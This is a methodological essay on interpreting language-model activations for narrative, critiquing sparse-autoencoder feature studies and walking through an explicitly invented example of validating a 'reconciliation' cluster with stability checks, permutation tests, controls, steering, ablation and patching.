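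Feature labels can be misleading. For example, Neuronpedia lists two labels for a GPT-2 feature from a different dictionary. GPT-3.5 described the feature as responding to storytelling elements, particularly "the overarching structure and themes", while GPT-4o mini described it as occurrences of the word "narrative". The second label is more plausible, because the feature is active on only about one token in 6,000, and the words whose probability it raises most include "narratives" and "arcs". The feature would activate on an academic article about the bus story, but probably not on the story itself. Liu and colleagues used data in which articles on literature count as non-narrative, so their selection would probably exclude a feature like this. Selecting features by their activity was therefore much safer than searching the labels for "narrative".

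According to *DECODE* (2026), different explainer models often produce contradictory descriptions of the same feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples in which new text written to match a Neuronpedia label did not activate the feature. One feature had a label about third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

### Narrativity, or past tense and pronouns?

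The larger problem is what the selected features have in common. The passages, described in *NarraDetect* (Piper and Bagga, 2025), come from 11 narrative genres, including fairy tales, memoirs and novels, and seven other genres, including contracts, scientific abstracts and Supreme Court decisions. The human ratings form two clusters, one below 2 and one above 4.

With data like this, a high correlation doesn't require any sensitivity to degrees of narrativity. Suppose half of the passages are stories, and ablation always harms the stories more than the others, but the harm is otherwise unrelated to the ratings. The Spearman correlation would be .75. For it to reach .84, the harm would also have to correlate with the ratings within each half, at about .36. The split alone therefore can't explain the SAE results, but it could account for most of the correlation. The neurons' correlations of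 .65 in Gemma and Llama are below what the split alone could produce.

Many things besides narrativity separate a fairy tale from a contract. Piper and Bagga trained a classifier only on parts of speech and penalised it for using information about specific genres, yet it still detected narrative passages with an F1 of .87. In an earlier study, they had GPT-4 score passages from the same collection on 15 features. The two that best distinguished narrative from non-narrative were a focus on characters and the past tense. In a lecture on telling fiction from non-fiction, Piper presented a rule that combines high rates of pronouns and past-tense verbs with six other cues. The rule classified 5,459 texts as fiction, only 252 of them wrongly.

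A set of features for "she", "he" and past-tense verbs could therefore pass the selection. It could also pass the test on human-rated passages, because removing it would do the most harm in stories, where those words are most common. The same is true of almost any features chosen for being more active on stories, provided that the model uses them for something. Testing on new passages rules out chance correlations in the first set, but it can't separate narrativity from properties that accompany it in both sets.

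The generated stories hint that tense matters. Liu and colleagues print the openings of Llama's responses to the bicycle prompt and to three others drawn at random. All four stories start in the past tense without ablation and in the present tense when event features are ablated. When agency features are ablated, three of the four become general statements about the topic, with no characters, and the fourth just repeats that transformation is a process of change.

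Gemma's results in Chinese, however, show that English verb endings can't be the whole explanation. Chinese verbs have no past-tense form, yet ablation still reduced Gemma's accuracy on Chinese story endings by 5 points more than random ablation did. Gemma might still have features for past events that work across languages. Characters and past events are arguably part of what makes a text a story, so some overlap is unavoidable. A past-tense report without characters and a present-tense story with few pronouns would help to show whether the features respond to anything more, but Liu and colleagues used neither.

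### Random sets that remove almost nothing

The random sets had as many features as the selected sets, but ablating them probably removed less. Most SAE features are inactive at any given token. GPT-2's SAEs allow 32 active features per token out of about 32,000 in each layer, so a random set of 695 features across all 12 layers would contain on average only about 0.7 active ones per token. Ablating it would often change nothing. A random set in Gemma would contain about 15 active features per token. The selected features are probably active more often, since a feature that is zero on nearly every passage can't correlate strongly with the ratings.

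This makes the near-zero correlations for random sets less informative, particularly in GPT-2. They show that removing very little of the activations has no special effect on stories, but not that removing as much as the narrativity-linked components contribute would have none. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), a study of model reasoning, uses a better control. It adds random features to a set until their combined vector is about as long as that of the target features.

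Even that wouldn't settle the question of tense and pronouns. A more demanding control would be to ablate features selected for their correlation with the share of pronouns or past-tense verbs, then compare the damage. Liu and colleagues also found components with correlations of −.5 or below, which are more active on non-narrative texts, but didn't study them. Ablating these would also be a useful comparison, because they were selected by the same procedure. If that also lowered accuracy on story endings by several points, the main result would look much less specific.

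### Are SAE features real parts of the model?

Some critics doubt that SAEs find a model's own units at all. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%.

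Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. In the strongest of these baselines, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

| Measure | Best baseline | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | .79 | .85 |
| Accuracy of feature labels | .87 | .90 |
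| Identifying a concept from one feature | .69 | .72 |
| Editing facts in the model | .73 | .72 |

An SAE can therefore have convincing labels even if its directions are largely arbitrary. Liu and colleagues reply to critics of SAEs that the labels were written before their study and still predict the dimensions above chance, but labels of near-random directions might do that too. However, a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so the baseline could still learn a good deal. When the directions were completely fixed, the variance explained fell to 0.58. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

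One of their explanations, that some of an SAE's tens of thousands of features will match almost any concept by chance, applies to narrativity. The difference between stories and contracts is also probably a large source of variation in activations, so many random directions would correlate with it somewhat. Running the same selection on a near-random SAE would show how many features pass the .5 threshold even when the SAE has learned nothing about narrative.

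In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined two standard scores that depend on removing the features most associated with a concept. One measures whether this harms a probe for that concept more than it harms probes for related concepts. When Chanin ablated 500 features at a time, both scores got worse as the SAEs trained for longer. Selective damage is therefore not a reliable sign that an SAE has found the right features.

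SAEs also give different results when retrained. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs on the same data from different random starting points and ranked each one's features by how much damage ablating them caused. In GPT-2, the top 50 features were less reproducible than features chosen at random. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

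Delisle and Tan trace this to extreme values in some activations, which put most of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction from many combinations of features, and each run finds a different one. The parts of these features that point in other directions cancel out, so removing one feature disrupts the cancellation and does a lot of damage. When they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models, but only 44% to 68% of features did across whole dictionaries.

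This problem is probably smaller for the narrativity study than for many others. Liu and colleagues selected features by correlation instead of damage and left out the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out that token reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Gemma-2-2B, 87% of the most important features recurred even without a correction. The GPT-2 results warrant the most caution.

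The choice of SAE may also explain some of the differences between Gemma and Llama. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated features that respond to a single word. They used several families of SAE, including the two that Liu and colleagues used for Gemma and Llama. With Llama's family, the word's rank among the model's predictions returned to within a factor of two of its original rank in 96% to 98% of cases. Features from Gemma's family were harder to replace. Llama's smaller losses on Russian, Chinese and Hindi stories might therefore reflect its SAEs rather than how it represents narrative.

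The criticisms weaken the account of agency, events and worlds more than the overall ablation result. Subtracting 1,211 directions from Llama's activations made it worse at stories but not at science questions, whether or not each direction is a real unit of the model. Delisle and Tan also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the subspaces spanned by features largely recur between runs even when the individual features don't. But sorting features into three groups assumes that each feature means something by itself.

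That assumption can be tested. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) ablates a feature in one SAE of an image model, then ablates its closest match in an SAE trained from a different random seed. The pair passes if the two effects differ by no more than half the size of the first effect. The same test on Llama would show whether ablating agency features still harms event sequencing more than ablating event features does when the features come from a different SAE.

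Some researchers avoid the problem by using SAEs only to suggest hypotheses. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses features to find wording typical of machine-written text, then builds classifiers from those cues. It cites an earlier study in which a feature for mentions of surprise or shock predicted how many people engaged with a news story. Researchers can check a claim like that by counting such mentions in new articles, even if the feature isn't a real unit of any model.

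## Checking a claimed narrative feature

Patterns in activations, like SAE features, can suggest a hypothesis about stories, but the hypothesis still needs testing. The example in this section is invented, including all its numbers. A researcher runs 2,000 short stories through a language model, records the activation at the last full stop of each one, and plots the activations with UMAP. About 180 endings form a cluster of their own. The researcher reads a dozen of them, finds people making up after a quarrel, and names the cluster "reconciliation". Here is one of the stories:

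> Nora and her brother Paul had not spoken since the sale of their father's farm. On Sunday he stood at her door with the old radio under his arm. She looked at it for a long time. Then she put the kettle on.

The story never mentions forgiveness, so the cluster might reflect the plot. It might also consist of stories about families, or stories that end in a kitchen.

### Repeating the plot

The easiest check is to run UMAP again with other random seeds and other numbers of neighbours. *ibUMAP* (2026) ran several UMAP programs five times on each of dozens of datasets without fixing the seed, and never got the same plot all five times. It measured stability as the share of each point's 15 nearest neighbours that two plots had in common.

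For a single cluster, the researcher can compare the members. Suppose the best match in a second plot has 170 endings, and 150 of them belong to the original 180. The overlap is

150 / (180 + 170 − 150) = .75

If the overlap fell to .2 when the number of neighbours rose from 15 to 30, the cluster would depend heavily on that setting.

However, a pattern can be stable and still reflect no real structure. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. In one dataset, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. Another dataset came from a single three-dimensional bell curve, which has no clusters, yet its plot showed the same false dense and sparse patches in every run. A new seed changes UMAP's random choices but not the sample, so any accidental unevenness in the sample remains.

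The paper therefore recommends adding a little noise to the data, or leaving out some points, before each run. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the problem without much loss of quality. The researcher could leave out a random tenth of the stories each time or, better, collect another 2,000 stories and see whether a similar cluster appears.

### What trustworthiness measures

Trustworthiness is a score for whether neighbours in the plot were already neighbours in the original activations. The definition in scikit-learn's *trustworthiness*, a standard Python function, is

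*T*(*k*) = 1 − [2 / (*nk*(2*n* − 3*k* − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ max(0, *r*(*i*, *j*) − *k*)

where *n* is the number of stories and *j* runs over the *k* nearest neighbours of story *i* in the plot. The number *r*(*i*, *j*) is the rank of *j* among *i*'s neighbours in the original space, with 1 for the nearest. With *k* = 15, a neighbour in the plot that originally ranked 12th adds no penalty, while one that ranked 115th adds 100. The factor in front of the sums scales the result so that the worst possible plot scores 0 and a plot with no false neighbours scores 1.

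High scores are easier to get than this range suggests. With 2,000 stories and *k* = 15, a random layout scores about .50. A plot that replaces 10 of each story's 15 closest neighbours with only moderately close stories, whose original ranks average 115, still scores .97.

The score is also an average over all 2,000 stories, and the cluster makes up only 9% of them. The cluster could be badly distorted without lowering the average much, so the researcher should calculate its score separately. Trustworthiness also doesn't account for original neighbours that end up far apart in the plot, which a companion measure called continuity penalises. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) tested UMAP and t-SNE on resampled data and found similar average trustworthiness, but distances in the UMAP plots varied much more from sample to sample.

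The formula's most serious omission is the size of the gaps between clusters, because it uses only ranks. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that any clustered dataset has an "impostor", a dataset with exactly the same t-SNE plots but almost no separation between its clusters. Adding the same constant to every squared distance produces the impostor and leaves t-SNE's probabilities unchanged.

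Suppose that the squared distance between two endings is 1 if they belong to the same cluster and 9 if they don't. The silhouette score, a standard measure of separation, compares the average distance to other members of a point's own cluster with the average distance to the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (distance to other cluster − distance within cluster) / (larger of the two)

The silhouette score here is (3 − 1)/3, or about .67. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the two distances from 3 and 1 to about 10.4 and 10.0, which lowers the score to about .04. Every ending keeps the same neighbours in the same order, so the plot's trustworthiness doesn't change.

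UMAP has a similar limitation. Its weights depend on how much further away a neighbour is than the nearest one, so adding a constant to all the distances doesn't change the weights. The researcher therefore can't use the white space around the cluster to judge how distinct reconciliations are. They also can't use the plot to say that reconciliations are closer to weddings than to funerals, although *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret distances between clusters this way.

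The next step is to look for the cluster in the full activations, for example with the neighbour links that Gordon and colleagues used. If it isn't there, the distinct group of endings was probably an artifact of the visualization, though a probe might still detect reconciliations.

Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, kept exploration and measurement separate in a study of models that detect suicidal posts. They explored the models' features with UMAP. To measure how distinctly a model represented a topic such as a financial crisis, they calculated the cosine distance between the average for posts on that topic and the average for unrelated posts. This comparison is informative because the topics didn't come from the UMAP plot. Comparing the 180 endings with the other 1,820 would be circular. UMAP grouped them by their activations, which guarantees some difference,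 so the researcher needs labels that don't come from the plot.

### Testing the name with readers

The researcher named the cluster after reading a dozen of its endings, so they can't use their own impression to test the name. They should first write down a definition, such as "two characters who were in conflict are on good terms again by the end". Several raters then apply it to whole stories in random order, without knowing which ones come from the cluster. If the researcher changes the definition after seeing the ratings, they have to repeat the test with new stories.

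Suppose the raters read 50 stories from the cluster and 150 from elsewhere. They find a reconciliation in 20 of the 50 (40%) and 30 of the 150 (20%), a difference of 20 percentage points. A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. The researcher keeps the cluster as it is, shuffles the raters' labels among the 200 stories, and recalculates the difference. They do this 999 times, and four of the shuffles match or beat the real difference:

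*p* = (1 + 4) / (1 + 999) = .005

The added 1s count the real arrangement as one of the 1,000. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, explain that leaving them out makes *p*-values too small. A result that no shuffle matched would get a *p*-value of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple tests can change. In their example, with 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a *p*-value of zero even if none had any effect.

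The test also assumes that the stories are interchangeable apart from their labels. If one author wrote 15 of the 50 stories from the cluster and often writes about quarrelling siblings, the result may reflect that author's habits. Shuffling labels only among stories by the same author would rule out this explanation.

Even if the *p*-value of .005 is sound and the association is probably real, "reconciliation" is a poor name for the cluster. Three in five stories from the cluster have no reconciliation. They might be reunions without a quarrel, or might simply end indoors. If the same rates hold for all 2,000 stories, the cluster contains about 72 reconciliations and the rest of the collection about 364, so the cluster holds only 17% of them.

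### Counting the tests

A *p*-value of .005 is also less impressive if the researcher tried many things first. Suppose they looked for clusters in 32 layers, had raters check ten concepts, and reported the best result. That makes 320 tests. If none of the concepts had anything to do with the clusters and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value of .005 or lower would be

1 − .995³²⁰ ≈ .80

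The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of .05 by the number of tests, which gives about .00016. With 999 shuffles, the lowest possible *p*-value is .001, so no result could pass. The researcher would need at least 6,399 shuffles.

Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary here, because neighbouring layers give similar results. A better approach is to recalculate all 320 scores after each shuffle, put them on a common scale, and keep only the highest. Each story's ten labels should move together, so that concepts which usually occur together still do. If the highest score equals or exceeds the real best score in 120 of 999 shuffles, *p* is .121, and the finding could easily be luck.

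*Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) uses a related correction. It looks for runs of neighbouring layers in which a measure differs between metaphorical and literal words, then uses permutations to check whether such runs could arise by chance. The difference passed this test in all five models the paper examined.

These corrections cover only the tests that the researcher counts. The researcher might also have tried several UMAP settings before the cluster appeared, or been just as willing to label it "homecoming" or "forgiveness". The cleanest solution is to choose one layer, one definition and one test, then apply them to new stories.

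### A network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis did not correct for the number of places tested, it found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to depend on the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment for language models, in which a version of BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. The activations of some components in various layers had "significant" correlations with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe could also predict this to some extent.

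According to the paper, the correlations probably would not survive a correction for multiple tests. The probe is a harder problem, because even a network with random weights turns different words into different activations, which a probe can use to predict the labels. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this, since the probe does predict the original labels better than chance.

The researcher should therefore repeat the analysis on a copy of the model with random weights. Suppose they now have raters label all 2,000 stories and train a linear probe to detect reconciliations. If the probe reaches an AUROC of .76 on the trained model and .71 on the random copy, the model's training accounts for little of the result. Control tasks and text-only baselines also address this concern.

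### Editing the stories

To find out whether the probe responds to the plot or to separate words, the researcher can edit the stories. For Nora's story, they might change the first sentence, the last one, or both, to get four versions. Only the version with both a quarrel and a kettle is a reconciliation. Suppose the probe gives the four versions these scores, before any conversion to probabilities:

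| First sentence | "Then she put the kettle on." | "Then she shut the door." |
|---|---|---|
| "had not spoken since the sale" | 3 | 1 |
| "had spoken every day since the sale" | 2 | 0 |

The reconciliation has the highest score, but this probe might know nothing about reconciliation. It could simply add one point for a quarrel and two for tea. To rule this out, the researcher can check whether the kettle matters more after a quarrel than without one:

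interaction = (3 − 1) − (2 − 0) = 0

If the first score were 5 instead of 3, the interaction would be 2, and adding separate cues could not explain it. A linear probe on averaged starting vectors would have an interaction of almost exactly zero for any set of four such stories, because averaging only adds up the words' separate contributions. The interaction is therefore a more demanding test than comparing two stories that differ in one sentence.

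The researcher would need many such sets, in which different characters reconcile in different ways, and the stories might still be unlike ordinary fiction. The metaphor study used 25 tightly controlled pairs and another 200 from natural text, which is a good compromise between control and realism.

Other edits can be automated, such as shuffling a story's sentences, which keeps the words but changes the order of events. If the two people now make up and then quarrel, they don't end up reconciled, so the probe's score should fall. The researcher can leave the final sentence in place to keep the last token comparable. The score could also fall because the model processes jumbled text poorly in general. To check for this, the researcher can test whether a probe for something that doesn't depend on order, such as whether the story takes place on a farm, still works on the same shuffled stories.

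Paraphrasing instead changes the words and keeps the plot. If the score falls when "put the kettle on" becomes "filled two cups", the probe probably depended on the wording. Raters need to confirm that the paraphrases kept the reconciliation. The researcher should also paraphrase stories without one, since a language model's paraphrases may share a style.

A researcher can test more specific suspicions by swapping names and settings. Nora and Paul could become business partners who fell out over a restaurant, or astronauts who fell out over a landing site. If the score drops whenever the characters aren't relatives, the feature probably responds to families.

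### What transfer does and does not show

The edited stories still come from the original collection, so the researcher should also train the probe on some authors and test it on others, then do the same with genres and languages. If the probe fails on new authors, it may have learned the habits of the authors it was trained on. If it succeeds in another language, it does not depend on English words, but it may still depend on names or settings.

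A probe that works on new data may still not measure the same thing as a probe trained on that data. In Yao and colleagues' study of rhetorical questions, probes worked on a new website but disagreed with locally trained probes about which questions were the most rhetorical. The directions learned from the two sites were also quite different, with cosine similarities of only about 0.2 to 0.4. The disagreement in rankings is more convincing than these low similarities, which would be weak evidence on their own because Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity is a mediocre guide to whether two probes agree.

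Text length helps explain the disagreement. The top 1% of Reddit texts ranked by the direction learned from Reddit averaged 189 tokens, compared with 126 for the direction learned from Twitter. The two directions agreed more at the bottom of the ranking, where they placed genuine requests for information. This makes sense if a question can be rhetorical in more ways than it can be a plain question.

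Even two probes trained on the same Reddit data, a difference of means and a trained classifier, disagreed. Their top fifths had an overlap of only about .25, so a new dataset isn't the only source of disagreement.

Two probes for reconciliation could detect different things, with one responding mainly to deathbed forgiveness and the other to kisses after a misunderstanding. To check for this, the researcher should train one probe on each of two story collections, use both to rank the same new stories, and read the highest-ranked stories from each. If the two lists have little in common, "reconciliation" is probably a loose name for several things that the model represents separately.

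### Steering, ablation and patching

So far the researcher has only read the activations. Steering, ablation and patching can test whether the model uses the direction, but they support different conclusions.

If steering along a direction raises the share of stories that end in a reconciliation from 10% to 30%, the direction can cause reconciliations. The model might still produce them through other mechanisms without steering. Raters should judge whether the characters reconcile at the end, since steering can change a story's vocabulary without changing its plot.

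Any large change to the activations may affect how stories end. If random directions of equal size raise the share to 25%, most of the effect is unrelated to reconciliation. One random direction is too few, since its effect might be unusually large or small. With 20, the permutation formula gives a *p*-value of 1/21, or about .048, if none has as large an effect as the real direction. A stricter control uses differences between the average activations of randomly chosen groups of stories, scaled to the same length. These differences lie along directions in which activations vary, whereas a purely random direction may have little effect on later layers.

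Steering can also work on average while failing on many individual inputs. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, steering was found to often have no effect on particular inputs, or the opposite of the intended effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* later examined the same model on 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction, and when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. The researcher can check both conditions before generating any stories.

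The study also made steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. So even if the reconciliation vector works, other vectors may work just as well, and its success wouldn't show that it is the model's own representation.

Ablation removes the part of each activation that lies along the direction. For a direction *d* of length 1,

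new activation = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

If ablating a claimed reconciliation direction makes the model write fewer reconciliations, or misread stories that contain one, the model probably needed something along that direction. Comparing the result with random ablations of the same size helps rule out general damage to the model. A negative result is weaker evidence, because another pathway may carry the same information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem overdetermination.

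Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) used it to find where models represent whether a sentence is metaphorical. It ran a model on a metaphorical sentence and stored the activations at every token and layer. It then ran the model on a literal sentence, replacing one activation at a time with its stored counterpart. The more a replacement changed the model's answer, the more influential that token and layer were.

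For Nora's story, the researcher could follow each ending with the question of whether she and Paul are on good terms. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are 3 after the kettle and −2 after the shut door. Copying the activation at the last full stop from the kettle version into the door version raises the log-odds from −2 to −1:

share of the difference restored = (−1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 20%

The activation at that full stop therefore affects the answer, but much of the information probably reaches the answer by other routes, such as attention to the words "shut the door". Copying an activation gives better evidence about the model's normal operation than steering does, because the model computed the copied activation from a story. However, the copied activation also carries other information from the kettle version. To test the direction itself, the researcher has to copy only the score along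 *d* and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

### Pushing a model into states it never enters

Copying part of one activation into another can produce a combination of values that no story would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric example. Suppose a model's activations for some class of input always lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle, even though each coordinate is normal on its own.

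They also tested three common methods on real models: patching along a difference of means, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, and copying a learned part of the activation. All three moved activations away from the range the models normally produce.

According to Grant and colleagues, the change these methods make is harmless if later layers ignore it, but harmful if it activates a pathway that normal activations never reach. They built small artificial examples in which such a pathway produced the behaviour the experimenter expected. A steered story might likewise end in a reconciliation because an abnormal activation makes the model finish quickly, and hurried endings tend to be happy.

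Straight-line steering has a related problem when the normal activations lie on a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) took a model that was predicting numbers from a bell curve with a mean of 300 and steered it in a straight line towards the activations for a mean of 700. When the predicted mean reached 500, the predictions were far more spread out than they should have been. Steering along the curve preserved the shape of the predicted distribution. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also compares the straight line with a path that stays on the curve. If story endings form a curve from open conflict to full reconciliation, the midpoint of a straight line between those two extremes might not correspond to an ending where a brother is half forgiven, or to any ending.

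Ablation can have the same effect. Suppose all endings score about 10 along the reconciliation direction, with a standard deviation of 1. The formula above sets every score to 0, which is ten standard deviations below the average. Replacing each score with the average also removes the differences between stories, but without creating such an extreme value.

The researcher can check for these problems by keeping the steered scores within the range found in real endings, and by measuring whether the altered activations are further from their nearest real neighbours than real activations are from one another. Grant and colleagues also added a penalty for unnatural activations when training one patching method. This reduced the divergence in a seven-billion-parameter model without making the method less accurate. An effect that appears only with pushes as large as those Jung and colleagues needed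 is weak evidence about how the model normally ends its stories.

Each check removes a different explanation of the "reconciliation" cluster:

| Check | Alternative explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Other seeds and UMAP settings | The cluster is an accident of one run |
| Added noise, omitted stories, new stories | The cluster reflects chance unevenness in the sample |
| Trustworthiness of the cluster, and clustering in the full activations | UMAP created the group |
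| Raters who don't know the clusters | The researcher saw what they hoped to see |
| Permutation test | The ratings match the cluster by luck |
| Correction for all layers and concepts tried | The best of many results was a lucky one |
| Same analysis with random weights | An untrained network would do as well |
| Four versions of each story | The probe adds up separate cues |
| Shuffled sentences | The order of events makes no difference |
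| Paraphrases | The probe depends on particular wording |
| Swapped names and settings | The probe detects families, farms or kitchens |
| New authors, genres and languages | The probe learned the habits of one collection |
| Comparison of the top-ranked stories | Probes with similar scores detect different things |
| Steering against random directions of equal size | Any push of that size changes the endings |
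| Ablation against random ablations of equal size | The damage is general |
| Patching between two versions of a story | The information is readable at that point but has no effect there |
| Comparison of altered and normal activations | The effect comes from states the model never enters |
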